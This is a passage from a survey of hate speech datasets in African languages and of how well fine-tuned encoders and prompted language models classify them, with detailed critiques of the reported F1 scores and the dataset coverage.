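Some datasets list Hausa among their languages but contain very little of it. A collection by Aliyu and colleagues has about 6,000 tweets on hatred of the Fulani, a largely Muslim people of West Africa, in English, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin. Gufu and colleagues report that 97.2% of it is in English, which leaves about 170 tweets for the other two languages combined. NaijaHate is a multilingual dataset of Nigerian tweets, and AfriHate reuses part of it for Nigerian Pidgin.

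### Kinyarwanda and Swahili

AfriHate may be the only public dataset of Kinyarwanda hate speech. Muhammad and colleagues reviewed earlier work on African languages and listed datasets in Amharic, Oromo, Yorùbá, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, but none in Kinyarwanda. If AfriHate is the only one, researchers can't test a Kinyarwanda model on posts that a different team collected and labelled.

Swahili has more data. An important early source is a set of tweets about a Kenyan national election, published by Ombui and colleagues in 2019 and labelled as hate, offensive or neither. Muhammad and colleagues relabelled tweets from this set for AfriHate. These tweets may partly explain why AfriHate's Swahili data emphasises ethnicity, because Kenyan parties often draw their support from particular ethnic groups.

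*Kiswahili Hate speech dataset* (Lisalitsa, 2026) describes a newer collection of 6,451 posts and comments, mostly by Kenyans, from Facebook and YouTube as well as Twitter. About 4,285 are neutral, 1,565 offensive and 601 hateful. Three annotators labelled them and settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote. Their agreement, measured by free-marginal kappa, was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for AfriHate's Swahili tweets.

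The searches used terms such as "Ruto" (Kenya's president), *maandamano* (protests) and *polisi* (police), so the sample consists largely of political arguments. Lisalitsa describes the small share of hate, about 10%, as a reflection of real social media, but the share among all Swahili posts could be far lower. The dataset is also meant to be in Swahili only, although many Kenyans mix Swahili and English in everyday posts.

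### Other languages

Ababu and Woldeyohannis published 12,812 labelled Facebook posts in Oromo, one of Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. The posts cover hate based on gender, religion and race, so they may help balance AfriHate's Oromo tweets, where the main target is politics. Ababu and colleagues have also published a dataset in both Amharic and Oromo.

AfriHate is the main source for Tigrinya and Somali, but its annotators agreed less often on these two languages than on any other in the collection. Hateful tweets make up 58% of the Tigrinya set, which leaves relatively few neutral examples for training a model to recognise harmless posts.

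Of South Africa's African languages, AfriHate covers Xhosa and Zulu but not Sotho, Tswana or the others. Xhosa is the only language in the table in which gender is the most common target. The most common target in Zulu is ethnicity, and in one published example the writer tells dark-skinned foreigners to stay away from Durban.

Research on Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal, is at an earlier stage. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,900 papers on African languages that found only 32 on Wolof, across all kinds of language technology. City dwellers mix Wolof with French, and few people follow the official spelling, because until recently schools taught almost entirely in French. A hate speech dataset would need to include this mixed, irregularly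 spelled Wolof to be of much use. Researchers have built a similar dataset for Bambara, a language of Mali, from Facebook and TikTok posts and comments in Bambara and French.

### Two datasets about gender

Two datasets from late 2026 concentrate on gender, a target with few examples in the older collections. They also include material from outside Twitter.

*ALTO* covers tech-facilitated gender-based violence, which includes online harassment, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). It has 3,022 items: 1,042 in Swahili, 1,026 in African French and 954 in Levantine Arabic. The team, mostly from the technology non-profit Meedan, worked with local organisations that ran tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger, where people could report abuse they had seen. Reports were uneven across the regions, so the team added posts from X, found with keywords that the local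 organisations had chosen.

The team used active learning to choose which of the collected posts to label. In this method, a model selects the posts it classifies with the least confidence, or those that differ most from the posts already labelled, for people to label next. This makes the most of a small annotation budget, but the resulting dataset doesn't reliably show how common each kind of abuse is. Without some selection, the team would have found very few examples, since a representative sample of 45,000 Kenyan tweets contained only 17 cases of gender-based violence.

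All the annotators were women from the regions concerned. Two labelled each item, and a third with more experience settled disagreements. Early discussions led to a rule that a post insulting a man with a slur for women counts as gendered, but usually not as gender-based violence. The Swahili items with a settled label include 268 cases of harassment or hate speech, 87 of doxxing and 12 of threats or incitement. The annotators agreed enough on only 635 of the 1,042 Swahili items for the team to use them in its experiments.

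Developers can download the data if they agree to use it only for its intended purpose and, in content moderation, only alongside human review. The release leaves out posts labelled as doxxing to protect victims, so outside researchers can't use it to train a doxxing detector for Swahili, the only one of the three languages in which the team found doxxing.

Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, collected comments from the 5,000 most-subscribed YouTube channels in each of Kenya, Nigeria and India between May 2025 and February 2026. They labelled 3,200 comments per country. Three local annotators first decided whether a comment referred to gender, then whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally.

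A negative label is broader than hate speech. It covers threats and slurs but also stereotypes, including flattering ones, and claims about how women or men ought to behave. The Kenyan set has 503 negative comments and the Nigerian set 734. A developer can't treat these 1,237 comments as examples of hate speech without relabelling them. The positive and neutral comments are useful too, because a crude detector may flag a comment that condemns violence against women if it uses the same words as a threat.

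For each country, Koch and colleagues drew 1,500 comments with keywords, 1,500 at random and 200 from comments with none of the keywords. Researchers can use the random comments to test a model on roughly the normal mix of comments under popular videos, which they can't do with AfriHate. They can also estimate how common a type of comment is. In Nigeria, for example, 9.2% of the random comments were negative about gender.

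The keyword lists were less useful than their length suggests. The AI model Grok 4 expanded the initial lists, and three local reviewers per country corrected them. Only 137 of the final 366 Kenyan entries appeared in the collected comments, and the proportion was similar for the Nigerian list.

The comments are also closer to how people write. About 51% of the Kenyan comments contain Swahili, 67% contain English, and 40% mix languages, according to automatic language labels. In Nigeria, 82% contain English and 18% Nigerian Pidgin. Nigerian annotators often disagreed about tone. In 306 of the 1,623 Nigerian comments about gender, no two annotators chose the same tone label, compared with 42 of 1,350 in Kenya. Some found phrases such as "man must hustle" descriptive, while others saw praise or a stereotype. They saw each comment without the video's title or the other comments.

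### What is missing

The table lists the larger datasets. Where the sources give enough detail, the sizes count only African-language material, but those for the Kenyan and Nigerian YouTube comments include many comments in English.

| Dataset | Language or country | Source | Size | Labels | Year | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesfaye and Kakeba | Amharic | Facebook | 30,000 | Hate or not | 2020 | Reused in *EthioLLM* |
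| Crowdsourced tweets | Amharic | Twitter | About 5,300 | Hate, offensive, normal, unsure | 2022 | Public |
| Ababu and Woldeyohannis | Oromo | Facebook | 12,812 | Hate, with themes | 2022 | Reused in *EthioLLM* |
| Hamburg and Bahir Dar tweets | Amharic | Twitter | 15,100 | Hate, offensive, normal | 2023 | Public |
| Ayele and colleagues | Amharic | Twitter | 8,258 | Hate, offensive, normal; target; intensity | 2024 | Public |
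| Tonja and colleagues | Amharic | Facebook, Twitter | About 52,000 | Combined from older sets | 2024 | Public |
| Aliyu and colleagues | Hausa, Yorùbá, Igbo | Twitter | 12,365 | Hate, offensive, neither | 2024 | Release planned |
| Muhammad and colleagues | 15 languages | Twitter | 90,437 | Hate, abusive, neutral; target | 2025 | Public |
| Lisalitsa | Swahili | Twitter, Facebook, YouTube | 6,451 | Hate, offensive, neutral | 2026 | Release planned, non-commercial |
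| *ALTO* | Swahili | Tiplines, X | 1,042 | Gendered or not; type of harm | 2026 | Public, with conditions |
| Koch and colleagues | Kenya, Nigeria | YouTube | 6,400 | Gender-related or not; tone | 2026 | Public |

AfriHate's 15 languages are less than 1% of those spoken in Africa. Some of the missing languages belong to large groups that are already known targets of hate. For example, one dataset focuses on hate speech against the Fulani, but nothing in the table is in their language, Fula, which is spoken across West and Central Africa. A detector trained on these datasets might catch some attacks on Fulani people in Hausa or English, but its training data would include no attacks on other groups in Fula.

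Most posts in these datasets come from Twitter, including nearly all of those in languages such as Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya and Somali. Facebook posts may be longer than tweets, and people may write differently in private WhatsApp groups than in public. Tiplines are one of the few ways to collect examples from private groups without monitoring everyone in them, but they capture only what people choose to report.

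Many of the posts are also old. The posts in AfriHate end in 2023, as do the Amharic tweets in the other datasets. Slurs change with events, and people invent new spellings to avoid moderation, so a detector trained on tweets from the Tigray war may miss the insults used in a later conflict. Collecting newer tweets has become harder because Twitter (now X) ended free academic access. The *ALTO* team had to type keywords into X's search bar and save the results with a browser script.

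Almost everything in these datasets is text. Gufu and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention to images, audio or video, and Amharic is unusual in having any work on memes and speech. The *ALTO* team left out reports from Instagram and TikTok because it was studying text. The datasets of YouTube comments also leave out any hate in the videos themselves.

Some groups barely appear as targets. Across the 15 languages in AfriHate, gender accounts for about 2% of target labels and disability for 1%. Eight of these languages have no examples of hate based on disability. Sexual orientation has no label, so annotators had to put it under gender or "other". As a result, researchers can't use the labels to measure how well a model detects attacks on gay people.

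## How accurate are models trained on these datasets?

Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned models on AfriHate, and the best has a macro F1 of 75.6 out of 100 for Amharic, 78.1 for Hausa, 77.1 for Kinyarwanda and 89.5 for Swahili. Results vary much more for other languages, where F1 for the hate class alone ranges from 91.2 in Igbo to 11.8 in Yorùbá.

### How fine-tuning works

Before a model can process a post, software called a tokeniser splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Splitting at spaces isn't enough for a language like Amharic, where one written word can mean "about the house" by joining a prefix for "about" to the noun for "house". Endalie (2026), who gives this example in *An Amharic sexually explicit content detection model*, used hand-written rules to separate such parts. Pretrained encoders usually use a vocabulary of pieces chosen because they occur often in the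 pretraining text. If that text includes little of a language, its words tend to break into many short fragments that carry little meaning.

The encoder starts with a list of numbers, or vector, for each piece of the post and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every vector based on the others. The Hausa word *aboki* can therefore have different vectors in a friendly greeting and an insult. After the last layer, a single vector *h* represents the whole post.

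The classification layer turns *h* into one raw score per label, z = Wh + b, where W and b are numbers that the model learns during training. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 2.0 for hate, 0.75 for abusive and 0.05 for neutral become probabilities of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

For each post, the training software compares these probabilities with the annotators' label by calculating the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that label. In the example, the loss is 0.36 if the annotators chose hate and 2.30 if they chose neutral. The software then calculates how each number in the model affected the loss and changes all of them slightly to reduce it. Muhammad and colleagues did this in batches of 32 tweets and went through the training data 20 times.

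The standard loss function weights every tweet equally, so a model can get a low average loss without ever predicting a rare label. The Yorùbá training set has 3,336 tweets, of which at most 50 are hateful, so most batches of 32 contain no hateful tweets. Developers can give the rare class more weight or show the model its examples more often, but Muhammad and colleagues describe neither adjustment and left most settings at their defaults.

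### Why the choice of encoder matters

Developers train an encoder on plain text before they train it on labelled examples. Typically, they hide some of the words and train the model to predict them from the rest of the sentence. XLM-R, a widely used encoder, was trained this way on text in about 100 languages, but few of them were African.

Muhammad and colleagues compared four models built for African languages:

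- **AfroXLMR** is XLM-R with further pretraining on text in African languages.
- **AfroXLMR-76L** is a later version that covers 76 languages, including all 15 in AfriHate.
- **AfriBERTa** learned from African languages from the start and has a vocabulary designed for them.
- **AfriTeVa V2** has a different design, based on Google's T5, which produces text as output.

Further pretraining on African languages gives a modest but fairly consistent benefit. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports results for sentiment analysis, a related task, in Amharic, English, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yorùbá. The further pretraining raised the average F1 of the base-size XLM-R from 71.5 to 72.8. Hausa gained 2.3 points and Yorùbá 2.5, while English lost 0.6. Even without further pretraining, AfriBERTa slightly outperformed the original XLM-R, with less than half as many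 parameters.

In AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues trained each of the four models on one language at a time, with five runs per model. AfroXLMR-76L had the best average over the 15 languages, at 77.5, followed by AfroXLMR (76.8), AfriBERTa (73.4) and AfriTeVa V2 (70.5). These are the means of the individual scores, and the published averages are up to two points lower. AfriBERTa scored only 30.5 on Algerian Arabic because its pretraining text included no Arabic script. Missing pretraining data mattered less for AfroXLMR, which had none in Twi or Tigrinya but came within two points of AfroXLMR-76L on Tigrinya and slightly beat it on Twi.

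Fine-tuning the encoder also appears to matter. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani, 2025) tested general text-embedding models on nine of AfriHate's languages, and the models scored between 45 and 55. Benchmarks like this normally keep the encoder fixed and use labelled examples to train only a simple classifier on top. These scores are well below those of fine-tuned models, though some of the gap may come from using fewer examples or a different measure.

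### Training on all the languages together

Muhammad and colleagues also fine-tuned one AfroXLMR-76L model on the training data for all 15 languages, and it had the best score in 11 of them. A multilingual encoder tends to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages, so a hateful tweet in one language can help the model recognise hate in another. This helps most when a language has few hateful examples. Compared with training on one language, pooling raised F1 for hate by 10.8 points in Zulu, 5.7 in Xhosa and 4.9 in Yorùbá. F1 for hate rose from 27.4 to 56.0 in Algerian Arabic, for which the Moroccan tweets were an obvious source of similar examples.

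Pooling can also make a model worse. F1 for hate fell from 80.5 to 72.8 in Hausa and from 52.8 to 49.1 in Nigerian Pidgin. These class scores come from a single run, so some of the changes may be due to chance. A developer who needs only a Hausa classifier still has reason to test a Hausa-only model before choosing the pooled one.

The same comparison isn't possible for Swahili. In the published table of class scores, the rows for the Swahili-only and Igbo-only models are identical to two decimal places. The numbers fit the other Igbo results much better than the other Swahili results, so the Swahili row is probably a copying error and too doubtful to use. The preprint by Muhammad and colleagues has the same duplicate row.

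The table shows the pooled model's results, with languages ordered by number of hateful tweets in the whole dataset. It leaves out the two Arabic dialects.

| Language | Hateful tweets | F1 for hate | Macro F1 | Score in main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 3,974 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 77.6 |
| Oromo | 2,293 | 80.1 | 69.9 | 77.6 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
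| Kinyarwanda | 1,268 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 79.6 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 49.1 | 63.7 | 69.2 |
| Twi | 443 | 60.2 | 63.7 | 78.7 |
| Somali | 388 | 32.9 | 60.9 | 72.3 |
| Hausa | 343 | 72.8 | 78.1 | 82.2 |
| Igbo | 251 | 91.2 | 88.3 | 89.9 |
| Xhosa | 210 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
| Yorùbá | 150 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 74.3 |
| Zulu | 147 | 79.6 | 84.3 | 86.8 |

The five languages with the most hateful tweets all have an F1 for hate of at least 78. Among the other languages, the number of hateful tweets predicts F1 poorly. The model detects hate far better in Igbo than in Nigerian Pidgin, which has more than four times as many hateful tweets.

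The Swahili model matches the final labels surprisingly closely, given that pairs of annotators chose the same label only 70% of the time. This may be partly because majority labels are more predictable than individual ones, and because Swahili has by far the largest training set, with 14,760 tweets. Much of the Swahili data also comes from older collections about elections, misinformation and negative sentiment. If hate is more common in one of these collections than in another, the model could score well partly by detecting which collection a tweet came from. Testing it on Swahili posts from an unrelated source would help show whether this is happening.

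### How an average can hide a failure

The pooled model scores 74.3 for Yorùbá in the main results table, but the class scores for Yorùbá are 84.0 for abusive, 82.4 for neutral and 11.8 for hate. On a test set with 100 hateful tweets, a model could score 11.8 by flagging 19 tweets as hate, being right about 7 of them and missing the other 93 hateful tweets.

The main scores, which Muhammad and colleagues call macro F1, appear to be weighted F1. The unweighted average of the three Yorùbá class scores is 59.4, so the 74.3 in the main table can't be macro F1 for the same run. Suppose the Yorùbá test set has 100 hateful tweets, the minimum the researchers set, and the rest are abusive or neutral in the same proportions as in the full dataset. Weighting the class scores by these shares gives 74.6, close to the reported 74.3. The same calculation gives 79.3 for Twi and 71.1 for Somali, compared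 with 78.7 and 72.3 in the main table, while macro F1 is only 63.7 and 60.9. Differences between runs could explain a point or two, but not the gaps of 11 to 15 points between macro F1 and the main scores.

This also affects the headline result. The pooled model's published average is 78.2, but its macro F1 scores average 74.3 and its F1 scores for hate average 67.0. *ALTO* gives AfriHate's Swahili score as 89.5, the true macro F1, but anyone who copies figures from the main table will overstate the results for most languages.

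A shortage of training examples probably doesn't fully explain the Yorùbá failure. At least 100 of the 150 hateful Yorùbá tweets went into the test set, but Zulu had even fewer left over, at most 47, and its F1 for hate is 79.6. Two other differences may help explain the gap. First, about 95% of the target labels in Zulu are for ethnicity, compared with only 41% in Yorùbá, where the rest are spread over politics, religion, gender and "other". One published Zulu example uses *amakwerekwere*, a derogatory word for foreigners, and if a few such words recur, a model can learn them from a few dozen tweets. Igbo fits this pattern, with 98% of its target labels for ethnicity and the highest F1 for hate. Second, the Yorùbá annotators agreed less often than the Zulu ones.

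A model that scored highly by recognising particular words rather than attacks would be worse at detecting hate speech than its score suggests. The score is also imprecise because the test set contains only about 100 hateful tweets, so a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, identified some of the hateful Yorùbá tweets, reaching an F1 for hate of 53.0 after being given 20 examples. AfriTeVa V2 may have done about as well. Its main score for Yorùbá is 79.9, the highest of any fine-tuned model, although the text of the study lists AfriBERTa's result as the best. If AfriTeVa V2 scored about the same as the pooled model on abusive and neutral tweets, its F1 for hate would be around 55.

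### Newer results

In *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), Belay, Azime and colleagues tried to improve AfroXLMR by pretraining it further on the kind of text it would have to classify. They collected 3.56 million sentences in 14 African languages, about half from X and half from news sites, and removed any that also appeared in their test datasets. NaijaXLM-T, a hate speech model, was similarly trained on Nigerian social media text. Researchers used it to select users for the experiment in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026).

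The table gives macro F1 on AfriHate before and after the extra pretraining.

| Language | AfroXLMR | AfroXLMR-Social |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 73.5 | 78.6 |
| Hausa | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| Igbo | 82.8 | 88.1 |
| Kinyarwanda | 75.3 | 78.8 |
| Oromo | 67.2 | 74.1 |
| Somali | 55.7 | 55.6 |
| Swahili | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Xhosa | 50.9 | 59.2 |
| Yorùbá | 53.4 | 77.9 |

In Belay and colleagues' results, the extra pretraining slightly lowered scores in Hausa, Somali and Swahili, although they write that it helped in every language. The amount of new text doesn't explain which languages gained. Hausa had about 670,000 new sentences and Amharic about 630,000, yet only Amharic improved. The Oromo gain is uncertain because the study gives the starting score as 67.2 in one table and 77.1 in another. If 77.1 is right, the extra pretraining made the Oromo model worse.

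Across the 14 languages with published scores, the average rose from 65.2 to 69.8, a gain of 4.7 points before rounding. Yorùbá had by far the largest gain, at 24.5 points, and without it the average gain is 3.1.

The Yorùbá score probably jumped because the model began to detect the hate class. A model that scores in the low eighties on abusive and neutral tweets and zero on hate has a macro F1 of about 55, which is roughly where AfroXLMR started. To reach 77.9 with similar scores on the other two classes, it would need an F1 of nearly 70 on hate. When Belay and colleagues added another round of pretraining, on unlabelled text from a different task, the Yorùbá score dropped back to 54.8. With so few examples, small changes in training may determine whether a model learns to detect hate at all.

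Zulu may have had the same problem. The published average for AfroXLMR-Social over all 15 languages implies a Zulu score of about 54, but Muhammad and colleagues reached 81.0 with a model trained only on Zulu. A developer with a few dozen hateful examples should therefore train the model several times and check the hate class after each run.

*Bilingual hate speech detection on social media* (Ababu, Woldeyohannis and Getaneh, 2025) covered Amharic and Oromo. Endalie gives the accuracy of the study's best model as 78.05%. The model was a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes the words of a post in order, both forwards and backwards. It used word vectors from FastText, which builds them from parts of words and can therefore handle words absent from the training data.

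### Why some studies report much higher accuracy

In their survey of low-resource languages, Das and colleagues describe an Amharic model with an accuracy of 97.9%, an LSTM that Tesfaye and Kakeba trained on posts from activists' Facebook pages. That score is more than 20 points above AfroXLMR's on AfriHate. Because an LSTM is a much weaker starting point than AfroXLMR, the gap suggests an easier task rather than a better model.

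The Facebook data has two labels, hate and free speech, while AfriHate has three because it separates hate from abuse. Random guessing is right about 50% of the time with two labels and 33% with three. The results also use different measures, and accuracy can hide poor results on a small class.

The Facebook posts also came from a narrow set of sources. *Amharic Facebook Dataset for Hate Speech detection* (Getachew, 2020) describes 30,000 items that appear to be the same data. They came from pages that had more than 50,000 likes and published mainly in Amharic, and only from posts with more than 300 comments. Comments under the same post often share its subject and wording, and people may paste the same comment many times. Unless the researchers kept each thread entirely in either the training data or the test data, the model could have been tested on text very similar to its training data.

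An accuracy of 97.9% is also hard to reconcile with how often people disagree about Amharic posts. In AfriHate, pairs of annotators chose the same label for 75% of the Amharic tweets. The labels on the Facebook posts may follow a simple rule that the model learned, such as whether a post contains certain words. The posts may also have been easier to label because annotators chose between two categories rather than three.

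Results for Amharic vary widely. Das and colleagues list an early classifier, trained on 6,120 Facebook posts and comments, with an accuracy of 79.83%. A newer encoder, fine-tuned on crowdsourced tweets from 2022 whose labels were often inconsistent, had an F1 of 50%. The datasets, labels and measures differ, so these figures don't show which model is better.

Balanced classes and simple criteria can also make a task easier. Endalie took a model already trained on hate speech, trained it further to detect sexually explicit Amharic comments, and reported an F1 of 94%. The dataset has 17,199 explicit comments and 17,511 others, and the annotators looked partly for explicit terms and sexual slang. The result shows that a model can classify Amharic text accurately when the categories are fairly clear, but it isn't evidence of how well models detect hate speech.

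Single-dataset studies are more useful for their internal comparisons, where the data and measure stay the same, than for their absolute scores. In *Hate Speech Detection Using Deep Recurrent Neural Networks for Amharic Text*, a thesis from Jimma University in Ethiopia, switching to FastText vectors raised accuracy from 81.6% to 84.8%, and adding the context of a comment raised F1 from 82.8% to 86.5%. Both changes could plausibly help on other datasets.

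### How many labelled posts a model needs

The first few hundred labelled posts bring most of the improvement. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on samples of 10 to 2,000 posts in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They drew ten samples of each size, because the performance of a model trained on 20 posts depends heavily on which 20 are chosen. They also tested whether fine-tuning on 20,000 English posts first helped.

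The table gives average macro F1 for XLM-T, a version of XLM-R further pretrained on tweets. The columns marked "English first" show results with one of the three English datasets the researchers tried.

| Language | Hateful posts in dataset | 20 posts | 200 posts | 2,000 posts | English first, 20 posts | English first, 200 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 42% | 40 | 70 | 78 | 63 | 73 |
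| Spanish | 42% | 48 | 70 | 81 | 66 | 75 |
| Portuguese | 32% | 42 | 67 | 73 | 63 | 70 |
| Arabic | 23% | 43 | 69 | 70 | 52 | 66 |
| Hindi | 12% | 47 | 47 | 56 | 52 | 56 |

Without English, the average rises by 21 points between 20 and 200 posts, but only by another 7 between 200 and 2,000. Röttger and colleagues found that the scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of posts:

F = β₀ + β₁ ln(N)

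Each doubling of the number of labelled posts raises macro F1 by about the same amount, which was 5.5 points for a Spanish-only model. Going from 1,000 posts to 2,000 therefore improves the score about as much as going from 10 to 20, but requires labelling 100 times as many new posts.

Hindi is the exception, and it may be the best guide to languages such as Yorùbá. Only 12% of the Hindi posts are hateful, so a sample of 200 contains about 25 hateful ones. XLM-T scores 47 on this data, the same as a model that never flagged anything would. A sample of 200 Italian posts contains more than 80 hateful ones, and the score is 70. The number of hateful examples therefore seems to matter more than the total, though Hindi may also be harder for other reasons.

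Collecting 200 posts in a new language would take more work than it sounds. The researchers sampled from datasets that other teams had already enriched with hate, whereas someone working on a new language would first have to find the hateful posts. None of the five languages is from sub-Saharan Africa, and all of them have more pretraining text than most African languages do.

English data helps most when there is little data in the target language. With 20 posts in the target language, it raised the average score from 44 to 59, but by 2,000 posts the difference had almost disappeared. It is an easy addition to try for a language with only a few dozen hateful examples. Röttger and colleagues also caution against relying on a test set collected in the same way as the training data. One Arabic model scored 70 on such a test set but only 26 on a separate set of test cases written to cover different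 kinds of hate, where a model that never flagged anything would have scored 23.

Another method uses models trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. Developers pair each post with a statement such as "this text is hateful", and the model predicts whether the statement follows from the post. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues, 2023) found that this worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning when labelled posts were scarce. Fine-tuning on English first was usually at least as good, and the inference method beat it only when the English data was unlike the test posts.

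Muhammad and colleagues tried a third method, SetFit, on AfriHate itself. SetFit trains an encoder to give similar vectors to posts with the same label, then fits a small classifier to those vectors. Its average score was 43.2 with 5 examples, 46.2 with 10 and 53.0 with 20. In SetFit, these numbers normally refer to examples per label. The score was still rising at 20 examples but was far below the 77.5 for AfroXLMR-76L trained on each full dataset.

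*ALTO* tested a small dataset of Swahili posts about gender-based violence. It used about 500 labelled posts, chosen through active learning, plus a similar number from an existing dataset that contained very few cases of abuse. The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 67.9 for abuse, compared with 51.5 for the best model tested without fine-tuning. Its recall was higher (78% against 39%), but its precision was lower (60% against 76%).

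Fine-tuning raised the rate of false alarms most on harmless posts that mentioned gender, from 19% to 66%. On other harmless posts, the rate rose from 4% to 22%. The fine-tuned model found far more of the abuse, but it often treated a mention of gender as a sign of abuse. *ALTO* reports better results from similar amounts of new data in Levantine Arabic (81.8) and African French (73.9), and attributes them to the larger amount of pretraining text in Arabic and French. If that is right, a few hundred more labelled Swahili posts would help less than a better encoder.

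## Can general-purpose language models do it without training data?

General-purpose language models can label posts in African languages without training on the task, but they do worse than fine-tuned encoders in most of the languages in AfriHate. Results vary widely between studies. GPT-4o labelled Amharic tweets fairly well in one test but did no better than chance on Amharic comments in another.

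### What goes into the prompt

In zero-shot prompting, a developer sends the model a definition of each label, the post and an instruction to choose one label. The model generates a short answer, and the developer's software reads the label from it. Few-shot prompting adds some labelled posts as examples. Neither method trains the model, so a developer can change the definition of hate speech by rewriting a sentence in the prompt. Few-shot prompting still needs labelled data, but 20 posts are much easier to get than the several thousand that training might require.

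Muhammad and colleagues wrote five prompts in English and averaged the results. The prompts differ in wording and order, and the fifth requires the model to explain its reasoning before it answers. The first prompt, as published, defines hate and neutral language but not abusive language. The other four define abusive language and give swearing, name-calling and profanity as examples.

A prompted model usually returns only a label, not a score for ranking posts, so *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports precision and recall for GPT-5.1 on representative tweets, but not average precision.

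### Prompted models on AfriHate

In the AfriHate tests, which show how models performed in late 2024, Muhammad and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and nine open models ranging from 0.4 billion to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o averaged about 62 with no examples in the prompt and 71 with 20, though its published scores for individual languages average almost a point more. The best open models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged about 37 with no examples. Gemma's average rose to 57 with five examples and 59 with 20.

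| Language | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 20 examples | Gemma 2 27B, no examples | Gemma 2 27B, 20 examples | SetFit, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 61.8 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 62.3 | 50.1 |
| Hausa | 56.9 | 58.3 | 29.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 62.5 | 74.9 | 42.1 | 66.1 | 57.4 |
| Swahili | 73.7 | 84.6 | 54.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 |

The Swahili scores for Gemma come from the study's appendix, because the main table appears to list accuracy for the open models in Swahili.

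Examples helped GPT-4o a lot in Kinyarwanda and Swahili but hardly at all in Hausa. Some open models were usable classifiers only when given examples. With none, Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 45% in Oromo, 19% in Swahili and 11% in Hausa. These figures are close to the share of hateful tweets in each language's test set, so the model was probably labelling almost every tweet as hate. Five examples raised its average F1 from 13 to 39.

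SetFit trains a small encoder on a few examples. Muhammad and colleagues also trained a version without any tweets, using only made-up sentences that named the labels. It averaged 37.4, about the same as the best open models given no examples. With 20 examples, SetFit was about 6 points behind Gemma and well behind GPT-4o. Uemura and colleagues tested a newer encoder, the Gemini embedding model, which doesn't clearly improve on SetFit. It scored 54.3 in Amharic, 52.4 in Hausa, 57.8 in Kinyarwanda and 74.1 in Swahili, all within about four points of SetFit.

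GPT-4o's lead over the open models is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because its scores in several languages appear to be weighted F1, like the main scores of the fine-tuned models, while Gemma's look like macro F1. In Twi, for example, GPT-4o scores 75.9 with 20 examples. Its class scores for the first prompt average 62.6, but weighting them by the probable make-up of the test set gives 75.9. Gemma's Twi score of 50.3 is far below its accuracy of 73.3%, which suggests that it is macro F1.

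Across all 15 languages, GPT-4o's class scores for the first prompt give an average macro F1 of 68.0. That is 9 points above Gemma, instead of 13, and about 6 points below the pooled fine-tuned model. Gemma is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o (67.1% versus 66.3%).

GPT-4o's results without examples are less certain. Its accuracy averages 47%, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 score in the sixties. Perhaps some answers contained no usable label, and the researchers counted these as errors in one calculation but left them out of the other.

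Belay and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on AfriHate. It scored 56.0 in Amharic, 59.2 in Hausa, 60.1 in Kinyarwanda and 78.0 in Swahili, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well. In the first study, GPT-4o's zero-shot score was almost 6 points higher in Amharic and 4 points lower in Swahili, so a gap of a few points between two prompted models from different studies may reflect differences in set-up more than differences between the models.

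### Where prompting beats fine-tuning

With 20 examples, GPT-4o detected hate better than the pooled fine-tuned model in five of the 15 languages. The largest gain was in Yorùbá, at 41 points. The other four were Algerian Arabic, Somali, Nigerian Pidgin and Kinyarwanda.

The fine-tuned model had very few hateful Yorùbá tweets to learn from. GPT-4o depends less on such examples because it can draw on what it learned about insults and threats from other text. However, the fine-tuned model did better in Xhosa and Zulu, where the datasets also have few hateful tweets. It led by 33 points in Xhosa and by 32 in Hausa. A developer could reasonably try prompting when a fine-tuned model has failed on the hate class, as in Yorùbá, but would still need labelled posts to test it.

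In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser compared prompting with fine-tuning in eight other non-English languages. Prompted models did worse than fine-tuned encoders on most sets of real posts but better on functional tests, which are short cases written to check specific kinds of hate. Some of the fine-tuned models' advantage on datasets like AfriHate may therefore come from training on posts that researchers found with the same keywords and gave to the same annotators as the test posts. Prompted models don't get this training, so their scores may drop less on posts from other sources.

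### Near-chance results in three Ethiopian languages

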